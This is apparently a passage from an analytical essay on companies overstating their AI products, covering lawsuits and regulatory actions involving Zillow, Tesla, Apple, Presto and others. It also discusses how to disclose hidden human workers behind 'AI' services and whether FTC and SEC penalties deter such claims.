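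In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, Judge Thomas Zilly (2022) dismissed the claims over one set of statements and let the rest proceed. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2022) explains that the dismissed claims concerned a forecast. Zillow later argued that its statements had too little to do with the bad news that hurt its share price. An appeals court disagreed, in a ruling that Zillow attached to its June 2026 request for Supreme Court review, *Zillow Group v. Jaeger* (2026). The company had suggested "progress" in strengthening its pricing models, and a few months later it closed the whole business because it had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices".

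A claim of "progress" would often be puffery. In Zillow's case, it described the current state of models on which the company was risking its money, and investors could compare it with the company's later explanation.

### Product names and missing features

A product name can also be an advertising claim, which the company repeats each time it uses the name. Two decisions about Tesla in December 2025 had different outcomes. On December 2, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an investor suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving. Pao and colleagues explain that Elon Musk had said people could drive more safely with the technology's help, not that it drove more safely than people, and that it still needed "a fully attentive driver".

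Two weeks later, California's motor vehicle department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were deceptive, even though Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. The two decisions are compatible because they applied different tests. The investors had to show that Tesla's statements were false in context and that it intended fraud or was reckless. The state asked what the names would lead car buyers to believe, and buyers may see the names long before any warning.

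The largest payment so far over advertised AI features came from a consumer suit that did not depend on how AI is defined. Apple had promoted the iPhone 16 with new AI features, including a more personal version of its assistant Siri. Buyers alleged that the phones arrived with "a significantly limited or entirely absent version" of those features. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement covering roughly 37 million devices, with expected payments of $25 to $95 per device, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

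If owners claimed for every device, the $250 million settlement would pay less than $7 a device. Even before lawyers' fees, it can pay $25 a device only if owners claim for at most 10 million devices, or about 27% of those eligible. The settlement gives little guidance on where the law draws the line, but it suggests that a claim about when a feature will arrive can cost a company more than a vague claim about how clever the feature is. Apple's shareholders sued separately over the Siri claims, and Apple's motion to dismiss was pending when BFA Law published *AI Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes*.

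The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own watchdog, reviews national advertising and expects advertisers to produce evidence for their claims. It is part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. In April 2025, a year before the Apple settlement, NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" because some of the features shown with them had not been released. In June 2025 it objected to Microsoft's claims that its Copilot assistant made people more productive. Microsoft had relied on surveys in which most users reported being more productive, and NAD concluded that the surveys measured users' impressions rather than their output.

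Fleischaker lists both among the recurring objections, along with objections to demonstrations that imply the AI always performs as well as it does on screen. NAD's recommendations aren't legally binding. But NAD can tell a company that a claim lacks support without deciding whether an executive was reckless, so it can act while people are still seeing the advertisement.

### The date on which a claim must be true

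AI improves so quickly that a falsely advertised product may become possible a few years later. AI agents can now fill in forms and complete purchases on unfamiliar websites, which no system could do reliably in 2020. The app that Nate's founder described is therefore possible today, but investors in 2020 were paying for a company that supposedly had it already.

A Delaware court applied this rule in April 2026. Movado PT Technologies was developing a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. In June 2020 its founders, the siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On, sent the investor Kevin Kulak a presentation claiming that its technology "provides fully autonomous exercise coach". He lent the company $250,000. Keren-Or later admitted under questioning that the company had no working product at the time and described the autonomous platform as a "vision".

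The founders argued that their statements were forward-looking. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2026), in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, rejected this because the presentation used the present tense and never described the technology as a work in progress. She judged the presentation against what the company had in June 2020. Itzik's excuse that he was "not a technical person" also failed, because a company's president should at least find out whether its only product works before asking for money.

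The chancellor entered a judgment for fraud, rather than just ruling on whether the case could continue, and did so without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. The judgment is therefore unusually strong evidence that a court will treat "fully autonomous" as a statement of fact. But the founders' lawyer had withdrawn two years earlier, and they offered no evidence to rebut Kulak's account that he relied on the presentation. A case against a company with a partly working app and a good legal team would have been a harder test.

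Honest forecasts get more protection. Under a 1995 federal law, a listed company generally isn't liable to its shareholders for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Investors can also lose if they can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In *Lamontagne*, the court treated Tesla's projected launch dates as forecasts of this kind. The protection doesn't cover claims about the present, and it applies to private suits rather than SEC cases. Most startups can't use it because their shares aren't listed.

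A publicly traded vendor of drive-through software could thus predict that its product "will handle 95% of orders by next summer", warn that accents and road noise may delay this, and probably avoid liability if the prediction turns out to be wrong. "We are on track for 95%" is riskier because it includes a claim about progress so far, which would mislead investors if the rate had been stuck at 25% for a year.

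LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its AI research tool. In a 2024 test, Stanford researchers found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting answers that were wrong or that cited a real source that didn't support them. LexisNexis could reply that it had promised only real, linked citations. That might defeat a charge of literal falsity, but a busy lawyer could still take "hallucination-free" to mean that the answers were reliable.

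Those error rates are out of date because vendors have replaced the underlying models. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three newer legal tools and ChatGPT had all outscored lawyers on a set of research questions, although it didn't test the products from the Stanford study. A lawyer who bought a subscription in 2024 could still use the Stanford results to challenge that year's advertising, and later improvements to the product would not be a defense. For a subscription bought in 2026, the lawyer would need a test of the version sold that year.

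A vendor would have trouble supporting "hallucination-free" even with an excellent product. If a tool answers 300 representative questions without a hallucination, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of questions) puts its true hallucination rate at anywhere up to 1%. A firm that asks 10,000 questions a year could then get 100 hallucinated answers. The vendor could prove "no hallucinations in 300 test questions", as long as it kept the questions and tested the version it was selling.

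## What an adequate disclosure of human involvement must say

A company that uses people to help run a service it markets as AI can often make its advertising accurate by telling buyers about them. Presto tried three times in late 2023 to disclose the human involvement in its drive-through ordering system, and its first two attempts gave investors the wrong idea of how much work people did. The case is unusually well documented because the SEC compared what Presto told investors with what its executives told each other. Its findings appear in a consent order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

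### Who took the orders at Presto

Presto Voice takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use was at a restaurant of the burger chain Checkers and ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing its own version elsewhere. When a driver spoke, software turned the speech into text and showed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system, and software read the confirmation back to the driver. This version needed a worker for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, could complete some orders by itself, but workers still entered about 70% of all orders.

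Speech recognition is a kind of AI, so Presto could have defended a phrase like "AI-assisted ordering", but in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". In January 2023 it also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant employees, so an order counted as free of intervention even if a worker in the Philippines typed in all of it.

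In October 2022 one Presto executive warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied "no supervision which isn't true". Three months later another objected that Presto was quoting 95% accuracy to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The second executive exaggerated slightly, since the software did transcribe the speech, but this description was more accurate than the one in the registration statements.

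A high accuracy figure can depend on human help. Another Presto executive wrote in January 2022 that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans". Hi Auto's marketing leaves it unclear how much of its system's accuracy is due to people. Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru* reports 94% accuracy when the system started at a chicken restaurant, and quotes a claim that the AI is more accurate than a person. But in a January 2024 sales sheet, Hi Auto (2024) attributed its accuracy to both software and "human oversight". If people were also overseeing orders at the chicken restaurant, the claim compared a person with a system that included human help.

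### Three corrections in about two months

Presto began correcting its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It first mentioned the remote workers in its annual report of October 11, 2023, which it attached to Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023). Presto said that its systems used a human agent to "enter, review, validate and correct orders". Taken literally, this could mean that a person entered every order, but Presto also called the workers "human oversight" and a source of "redundancy", which both suggest a backup for software that already works. Because Presto didn't give the share of orders that people entered, an investor could not tell whether it was 5% or all of them.

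On November 17, Presto disclosed that "over 70%" of orders required a human agent. That figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and Presto didn't mention that workers entered every order everywhere else. The disclosure was literally true, since 100% is also over 70%, but most readers would have guessed a figure in the seventies.

Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), filed on December 14, was much better. Presto explained that workers entered about 70% of orders at the test sites and 100% at all other sites using its own technology, and that its non-intervention rate, which then averaged 85%, did not measure remote workers' involvement. Even when the software completed an order at a test site, a person was supervising and ready to correct it. But Presto didn't disclose how many orders came from the test sites, so readers could not calculate the overall share that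 people entered. It also didn't disclose how often the finished orders were wrong.

Presto's advertising changed too. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* reports that in August 2023 the company claimed to take "over 95%" of orders "without any human intervention". Four months later it claimed "up to 95%" without "any restaurant staff intervention". The new wording is more honest because it rules out only intervention by restaurant staff, but it also changes 95% from a minimum to a maximum.

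Some evidence suggests that the earlier statements misled professionals. According to the SEC, one analyst who covered Presto's shares thought the published rates counted any human intervention. The analyst learned the extent of human involvement only from the November filing, five weeks after the October report first mentioned it. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank who had studied one of Presto's filings still had to ask whether Hi Auto was "providing the underlying AI technology". Presto had named Hi Auto as a partner in a press release the year before, but the SEC concluded that brief mentions like this didn't tell investors how heavily Presto depended on Hi Auto.

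Like Cox Media Group, Presto relied on what its supplier, Hi Auto, told it. It published completion rates of 95% to 99% for the Checkers restaurants using Hi Auto's figures, which it had not verified. The SEC also found that Presto had no adequate basis for claiming that these units eliminated human order-taking, because it didn't know in detail how much Hi Auto relied on people. A reseller therefore has to question its supplier before it can write an accurate notice.

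### One day of orders and three automation rates

An example shows why Presto's figures were so confusing. Presto did not publish the split between test sites and original sites, so the one here is invented. Suppose Presto's own technology handles 1,000 orders in a day, 900 at original sites and 100 at test sites. Remote workers enter all 900 orders at the original sites and 70 at the test sites, or 970 in total. Restaurant employees step in on 150 of the 1,000.

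| What counts as human involvement | Orders without it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant employee steps in | 850 | 85% |
| A remote worker enters the order | 30 | 3% |
| Anyone enters, takes over or supervises the order | 0 | 0% |

All three rates are correct. A restaurant manager deciding how many employees to schedule needs the 85%. An investor needs the 3%, because remote workers cost money even if the restaurant never notices them. Presto recognized this in its December presentation to investors, which set a target of processing 70% of orders without its agents by the end of 2024 and tied shorter agent hours to higher profit margins. The 0% is the relevant rate for a claim like "no human involved".

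The overall share of orders that remote workers enter also depends heavily on the percentage of orders that come from test sites, which Presto left out. If that percentage is *p*, remote workers enter 100 − 0.3*p* percent of all orders. This is 97% in the example, where *p* is 10, but it would be 85% if half the orders came from test sites. Presto could then have truthfully reported both that 85% of orders needed a remote worker and that 85% needed no intervention.

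The rate can also change depending on which interactions are counted. Presto left out those that don't result in an order, such as a delivery driver picking up food. Leaving out delivery drivers seems reasonable, but the same rule could exclude customers who drive away because the software keeps misunderstanding them. In the example, adding 50 such customers as failures would lower the rate from 85% to 81% (850 out of 1,050).

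Averages can hide differences between restaurants. Suppose one restaurant has 900 orders and a non-intervention rate of 80%, and another has 100 orders and a rate of 95%. The average of the two rates is 87.5%, but only 81.5% of all orders went through without intervention. A vendor should average over orders rather than restaurants, because a customer is much more likely to be at the busy restaurant.

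### Five questions to answer

These problems suggest a fairly simple test. An adequate disclosure to a business buyer or investor should answer five questions:

- What do people do, and do they do it before or after the customer gets the result?
- In what share of tasks do they do it?
- How did the company count, and over what period?
- Do these people see or hear personal information?
- Does the service still work if they are unavailable?

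Presto answered only part of the first question in its October report. In its November filing, it gave a misleading answer to the second. In its December filing, it answered the first well, the second partly and the third fairly well. Presto also told investors in its annual report that restaurant guests were "unaware of the human oversight", and presented this as a strength. Not knowing about the oversight probably does little harm to someone ordering a burger. But if a company said the same about a service that reads medical bills, it would be admitting that it was hiding something its customers would want to know.

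How a vendor counts matters because automation rates change quickly. A vendor that tests a system in January and quotes its best week's rate in December may be describing a product that no longer exists, or one that only a few customers have. A sensible default would be the rate for the most recent full quarter across every site that uses the product. A vendor with good results from a newer version can report them separately and say how many sites have it.

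Presto's next product shows why a buyer should also ask how the system performs without the workers. In 2024 the company introduced Pure AI, which removed the remote workers and referred difficult orders to restaurant employees. Gee Lefevre, then interim chief executive, argued that the remote workers had stepped in too often, which limited what the software could learn (from Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*). Presto warned the restaurants testing Pure AI that performance would probably be worse at first. Lefevre later called its efficiency "significantly higher" than before but declined to give exact numbers.

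A change like this could raise the automation rate as the vendor counts it while giving the restaurant more work. Suppose remote workers had handled the 70 most difficult of every 100 orders, and the improved software can now complete 50 of those. The vendor no longer needs remote workers, but the restaurant's own employees must handle the other 20. A notice that mentioned only the remote workers would make this look like a pure improvement.

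Not everyone needs answers to all five questions. A shopper mostly needs to know whether people see personal information and, if the service is important, whether it depends on human workers. The earlier proposal for a legal duty to disclose would likewise give figures only to business buyers. Whether or not the law requires a notice, a company that mentions its workers must avoid half-truths, and the five questions can help it check for them.

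### Placement, timing and fine print

A disclosure must also reach the people who need it in time. Presto first mentioned its remote workers in the technology section of an annual report. Analysts have reason to read annual reports, but a franchise owner who had read that Presto handled over 95% of orders without people would be unlikely to look there for a correction.

In 2013 guidance on online advertising, FTC staff advised companies to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, and not to put essential information behind a link. If a vendor's website promises "AI-powered ordering", the sentence disclosing human involvement should appear directly underneath, in type of a similar size. It should also appear in the sales proposal, because the person who signs the contract may never have visited the website. The FTC's July 2026 proposal on steered AI answers likewise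 calls for repeated disclosure.

A disclosure that contradicts the headline claim is inadequate wherever it appears. Under the 2013 guidance, a disclosure can qualify or limit a claim, but a company has to change a claim that the disclosure contradicts. One way to check is to read the claim and the disclosure together and see if a buyer would have to abandon the ordinary meaning of the claim. "AI takes most of your orders" is consistent with "our staff take the rest." But "no human involved" is inconsistent with "remote staff enter some orders," even if both are in large type at the top of the page.

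"AI-powered ordering" is harder to assess, because it can be literally true even when people enter 97% of the orders. But if restaurant managers take it to mean that software enters the orders, a notice disclosing the staff's role contradicts the headline as they understood it. The vendor would be safer with a less exciting headline like "remote order-taking with speech recognition", which needs no footnote.

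Presto's case also shows why the narrow duty proposed earlier would require notice before people commit themselves. Its merger partner had raised about $55.5 million in connection with the merger in September 2022, and Presto raised about $9.5 million more in May 2023. Presto's corrections came too late for many of its investors, because even a perfect notice in December 2023 could help only people who had not yet decided.

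Disclosures in long contracts also need updating. Suppose a vendor accurately tells a restaurant chain at signing that people complete 6 of every 100 orders. A year later the vendor adds a complicated new menu, and the figure rises to 30. The original disclosure was accurate, but the vendor would mislead the chain by using the old figure to sell a renewal. The chain can avoid this problem by requiring a new figure every quarter.

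### What Amazon, 1X and driverless vehicle companies disclose

Companies seem more willing to describe what their workers do than to say how often they do it. Amazon's Just Walk Out system, for example, uses cameras and sensors to identify what shoppers take, so they can leave without going to a checkout. In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the system from its US grocery stores, the press reported that workers had been involved in 700 of every 1,000 shopping sessions in 2022.

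Amazon (2024) denied that the system "relies on human reviewers watching from afar". It said its staff labeled shopping data to improve the software and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in the interview *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* that when the software is not confident enough about what a shopper took, a person may check the video before the shopper gets a receipt. This doesn't contradict Amazon's statement, since recorded video isn't live, but someone who had read only the statement would probably assume that nobody checked the video before billing.

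Kumar called the share of receipts that people reviewed "very small", and an Amazon spokesperson called it a "small minority" of visits, according to Entrepreneur. When asked for the percentage, Kumar replied, "We don't share those numbers." He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high but acknowledged that, to train the software, Amazon had labeled a significant portion of early sessions in its larger stores after shoppers received their receipts. The press and Amazon may therefore have been counting different things. Amazon could have largely settled the dispute by publishing separate figures for checks before the receipt and labeling after it.

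The robotics company 1X tells customers about its workers before they pay the $200 deposit for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X began taking orders in October 2025. The company writes on the NEO product page that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. The order page lists "Scheduled Expert Mode" next to "Autonomy".

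The disclosure is well placed, but its wording is rather soft, because "guide" and "remotely supervise" suggest that the robot does the work while someone watches. Fortune (2025) reported more plainly that customers would schedule a cleaning session and a remote operator would "execute the chores". According to The Jerusalem Post, Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, conceded that operators would do most of the work at first. The blog The NESS (2025) concluded from early reports that nearly every household chore would need an operator. In July 2026, Mielnik still expected operators to control the robots when they reached American homes late that year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026).

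*NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), listed folding laundry among the tasks the robot would do at "the click of a button or a simple verbal command", but the order page gives laundry as an example of a task for Expert Mode. A clearer notice would list what the robot can do alone on the day it arrives, which according to the announcement is open doors, fetch items and turn off lights. If Børnich's account is still right, the notice would also disclose that for most other chores, a person will control the robot and see the home through its cameras.

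Børnich said that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered to agree that operators could look into their home. Owners can blur people, set areas that the robot may not enter and decide when an operator can take control. But according to 1X's FAQ, which appears in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can also "always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. This may mean that owners can stop 1X from training on the video but can't stop an operator from seeing it. 1X should tell customers whether that is the case.

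Driverless vehicle companies publish quite a lot about remote assistance, but not how often their vehicles need it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents answer specific questions from its cars rather than watching them continuously, and that the cars can reject the advice. The post also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so the roughly 70 agents on duty can spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That could mean one long request in every ride, ten very short ones, or none in most rides and a long one in a few. Waymo doesn't say what agents can see or hear of the passengers.

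Senator Markey's letters had asked the companies for more useful figures, namely how many remote sessions took place per mile or per trip and what proportion of them changed what the vehicle planned to do. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora records every remote session, so it could presumably have counted them. It did explain that when nobody answers, the truck would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway, but it didn't say how often that happens, which a customer waiting for a delivery would want to know.

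May Mobility did give a reason for refusing, in a reply that Markey's office published with Interiano's. It argued that its rate of remote sessions was changing constantly and that companies had no standard way of measuring it, so the numbers "could be misleading". This is a fair objection to ranking companies by their own figures, and Presto's 95% shows how misleading such a figure can be. But it's a weak reason for publishing nothing, because May Mobility could have given a number with its definition and date, as Presto eventually did.

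### Wordings that pass and fail

The following examples apply the test to companies whose staff label training data, review exceptions or do most of the work. The percentages are invented.

| What people do | Wording | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label training data | "We may use your data to improve our services." | Fail | Doesn't mention that people will see it |
| Label training data | "After we process your receipts, our staff look at some of them to train the software. You can opt out here." | Pass | Tells users who sees what, when and how to refuse |
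| Review exceptions | "AI with human oversight" | Fail | Could describe 1% of tasks or all of them |
| Review exceptions | "Software reads most receipts. Our staff read the ones it can't." | Pass for consumers | Clear, but a business buyer also needs the share |
| Review exceptions | "From April to June, our staff completed or corrected 6 of every 100 receipts before delivery." | Pass | Gives the task, share, period and stage |
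| Do most of the work | "AI-powered ordering. Some orders may require human review." | Fail | "Some" and "may" badly understate 97% |
| Do most of the work | "Our staff take your customers' orders remotely, using speech recognition. Last quarter they entered 97 of every 100." | Pass | Describes the service as it is |

Even the best of these sentences are only part of a full disclosure, because a business buyer would still need to know what happens when the staff are unavailable. The word "may" is especially suspect because it is misleading if a person sees nearly all the receipts, although it is accurate if the company really doesn't know whether a person will see a given one.

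The phrase "human oversight" is also inadequate, because it discloses only that people have some role. Hi Auto put it near the top of its sales sheet, where a restaurant manager would probably notice it, but the manager might imagine a supervisor who occasionally glances at a screen.

Companies also tend to say that their use of people is normal. Presto wrote that "most AI systems" rely on a combination of machine learning and people, and Amazon described its human reviewers as "no different" from those of other AI systems that value accuracy. Such statements may well be true, but they are poor substitutes for a figure on human involvement, because what is common among AI companies may still surprise their customers.

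### Whether people notice and understand

There seems to be little direct research on notices about hidden workers, but studies of other notices suggest that few people read fine print. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

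In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed absurd conditions in the terms of service, including one that required users to give up their first-born child as payment. People who overlook such a condition will also overlook a clause about "third-party personnel who assist in processing".

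Short labels can work better, but their position and wording matter. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans's *Going Native* (2016) tested labels on online articles that were really advertisements. More readers recognized the advertising when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than when it was above the headline, apparently because people skip the top of the page. "Advertising" and "sponsored" also worked better than vaguer terms. "Our staff read your receipts" would probably work better than "human-in-the-loop processing" too, but this is an untested guess.

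Experience with driverless cars suggests that publishing information is not enough to inform the public. Aurora has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019, and Waymo published a detailed description in 2024. Yet in 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said the practice had been "largely unknown to the public" before its investigation. This is weak evidence, because the office cited no survey and had an interest in presenting its findings as new, but few passengers read a company's technical blog before taking a ride.

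Presto is a small example of how people can notice a disclosure and still get the wrong idea. Between the November and December filings, Gizmodo reported that Presto needed a person's help with 70% of its orders. The true figure was probably well above that, but the reporter had drawn a natural conclusion from the disclosure's misleading wording, "over 70%".

A company could test its own notice for this problem cheaply by showing it to 200 potential customers and asking, "Out of 100 orders, how many do you think a person enters?" If the true answer is 97 and the typical guess is 10, the notice doesn't work. The company should also check how widely the guesses vary, since half the readers might guess 5 and the other half 100. And it should show the notice as customers will see it, on a web page with the headline, pictures and price, because people paid to read a sentence on its own will read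 it more closely than customers would.

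## Whether the penalties deter, in the United States and elsewhere

A company that knows how to write an honest notice may still decide that it will make more money by staying silent. It loses some sales if it mentions the call center, but hiding the call center hurts it only if an agency, an investor or a customer finds out. This comparison matters to all three views of the law. If penalties are too small, companies will ignore a new disclosure duty as easily as they ignore the existing ban on deception. Penalties that are too large will lead honest companies to say less than they could.

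### How large a penalty must be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described breaking the law as a kind of gamble. Suppose a false claim earns a company an extra profit of G, and the company has a chance p of being caught and facing a sanction of S. To make the claim unprofitable on average, S must exceed G divided by p.

If the drive-through vendor earns an extra $1 million by advertising "no human involved" and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the sanction must exceed $10 million to deter it. If the vendor only had to give back the $1 million, it would still gain $900,000 on average. Refunds, legal fees and lost customers count toward the $10 million, along with any fine.

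Delay raises the figure. Cox Media Group, for example, didn't have to pay until about two years after it stopped selling its listening service. If a vendor pays three years after making its money and could earn 10% a year in the meantime, the $10 million becomes $13.3 million.

A startup that exaggerates its use of AI may gain investment rather than sales. *Caught up in the AI rat race* finds that competitors' technological advances push some companies to overstate their AI investment, which brings in more capital but makes them less efficient. A founder who raises $10 million on a false automation rate might gain a salary, money from a share sale and another two years to make the software work. This personal gain is hard to calculate because the founder doesn't keep all the money raised.

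Raising the maximum fine stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the company owns. If the vendor has only $2 million, a $10 million judgment hurts it no more than a $2 million one, and the false claim is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. Many companies that sell AI-branded services are small and young, so this is probably common.

Large penalties can also deter honest companies from making true claims. Suppose a vendor with a true claim thinks there is a 1% chance that an agency will wrongly punish it. If the sanction is $10 million, making the claim has an expected cost of $100,000, so the vendor will drop any claim worth less than that. This is a good argument for restraint, although its strength depends on how often agencies make such mistakes.

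### The chance of getting caught

Nobody knows how likely a company is to get caught. The FTC filed thirteen AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two law firms must be using different definitions.

The number of companies that should have faced a case is even harder to estimate. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites two studies of Chinese markets that put the rate of large gaps between what companies say about AI and what they do with it at 12% to 15%. Such gaps do not necessarily involve false claims, and Chinese companies may differ from American ones.

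As a rough illustration, suppose that 12% of AI vendors overstate their technology. Gartner counted about 1,000 vendors in 2017, which would mean 120 offenders. Thirteen cases would then make the chance of getting caught about 11%, close to the figure in the example. But there are surely many more vendors now. With 10,000, the chance would be about 1%, and the sanction for a $1 million gain would have to exceed $90 million to deter. Some of the thirteen cases were mainly about promised income, so the chance is even lower for a company that only exaggerates its AI.

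The chance is probably lower still for a vendor with hidden typists, whose customers get what they ordered.

### What defendants had to pay

The payments in the main US cases are far below $10 million.

| Defendant | Judgment or penalty | Amount the defendant had to pay | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | $193,000 | Notice to subscribers, limits on claims |
| Workado | None | None | Notice to customers, evidence for claims |
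| Cox Media Group and two partners | $930,000 | $930,000 | 20 years of oversight |
| Air AI | $18 million | $50,000 | Ban on selling business opportunities |
| FBA Machine | $15.7 million | Part of it | Ban on selling business opportunities |
| Delphia | $225,000 | $225,000 | Censure, order to stop |
| Global Predictions | $175,000 | $175,000 | Censure, order to stop |
| Presto | None | None | Order to stop |
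| Kubient's former chief executive | Criminal sentence | Not a money case | A year and a day in prison |

Excluding FBA Machine, these companies nominally owed $19.5 million but had to pay only about $1.6 million, or 8%. The whole difference comes from Air AI, because the FTC suspended most of the judgment against it after finding that the company and its operators couldn't pay. According to Digital Policy Alert, the suspension depends on the defendants' sworn statements about their finances, and they had 60 days to pay the remaining $50,000.

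According to CFO Dive, the FTC alleged that Air AI took roughly $19 million from its customers. The $50,000 is about 26 cents for every $100 the company allegedly took. The operators may well have spent the money, and revenue isn't profit. But if $50,000 had been the only sanction, even operators certain of getting caught would have had little reason to avoid the scheme.

The smaller settlements are harder to judge because the agencies didn't publish what the defendants gained. The $880,000 that Cox itself paid could have been several times its profit from the listening service or a fraction of it. The payment was at least funded, since Cox's lawyers already held the money in escrow when the order became final, according to the advertising news site PPC Land.

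The announced amount of a judgment, such as $18 million, may deter other companies more than the amount collected if they read only the headline. But their lawyers will notice that the judgment was suspended.

### Why the FTC's awards are small

The FTC used to collect much larger sums. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for "a permanent injunction", and for decades courts also used it to order refunds and the return of profits. This section was the FTC's main way to get money for a first violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

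In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in the case to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The justices held that the power to grant injunctions doesn't include the power to award money.

The FTC can still seek refunds, but as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, it must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings. It must then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, even though it can establish deception under Section 5 without showing fault.

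In March 2026 a federal appeals court put even this slower method in doubt. The FTC had ordered Intuit to stop advertising TurboTax as "free" in ways the agency considered deceptive. The court threw out the order, holding that letting an administrative law judge decide a deceptive advertising claim violates the separation of powers (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) wrote that the decision "fundamentally disrupted" the FTC's approach in that circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national advertiser could usually choose this one. Under the two rulings, the FTC must win an administrative order before it can ask for refunds, but it cannot win one in part of the country.

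The decision doesn't directly affect consent orders, because the companies agreed to them. But it weakens the FTC's position in negotiations, since a company deciding how much to offer will consider what the agency could win if talks failed.

Fines for a first violation of Section 5 are also rare. The FTC can seek them from a company that knew the agency had already found the practice deceptive in a contested case, but consent orders don't count. DoNotPay, Workado and Cox all settled, so the FTC can't use their cases to seek fines from other companies that make the same claims.

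If a company breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can sue directly for refunds, and for penalties if the company knew about the rule. The FTC charged Air AI under its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. The availability of such rules helps explain why the largest judgments are in cases about money-making schemes, while Workado, whose false claim was purely about AI, paid nothing. It also strengthens the case for a specific disclosure rule, which would make both refunds and penalties easier to get. Congress could make refunds, though not penalties, easier to get in every industry by restoring the FTC's refund power. The House passed a bill to do so in 2021, but the Senate did not.

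### What the SEC and the states can collect

The SEC has broader powers. In its cases, a court can make a defendant return any profits and pay a penalty as large as the gross gain. Together these take twice what the defendant made, which deters only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%.

The SEC's settlements vary widely. The truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million over its founder's claims, while Elizabeth Holmes paid the SEC $500,000 after Theranos had raised more than $700 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. The AI cases so far are at the low end. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) argues that the SEC should enforce the law aggressively. Others prefer restraint, including Chen Wang, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026). In an article about the SEC's proposal on advisers' conflicts of interest, rather than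 about AI washing, Wang favors transparency and targeted enforcement over broad restrictions on AI.

State attorneys general can often seek fines for a first offense. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general are applying existing laws to companies that overstate what their AI can do, especially when a product is marketed as a replacement for a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. But they don't always seek fines. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI summaries of patient records had a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the company paid nothing and agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy and to warn customers about harmful uses.

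### Bans, notices and prison

For some defendants, the other sanctions matter more than the payment. The ban on Air AI's operators selling business opportunities deprives them of any future profits from such sales. The ban is narrow, however, because they can still sell conversational software if they describe it truthfully.

The order places Cox and its partners under 20 years of oversight, according to PPC Land. The companies must give the order to their managers and save each advertisement it covers. For five years, they must also keep any test or study that casts doubt on their claims, and any records suggesting that they broke the order. FTC staff may pose as customers without warning.

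Compliance could cost more than the payment itself. If it costs $20,000 a year in staff time and legal fees, the total over 20 years would be $400,000, almost half of Cox's payment and 16 times the $25,000 that each of its small partners paid.

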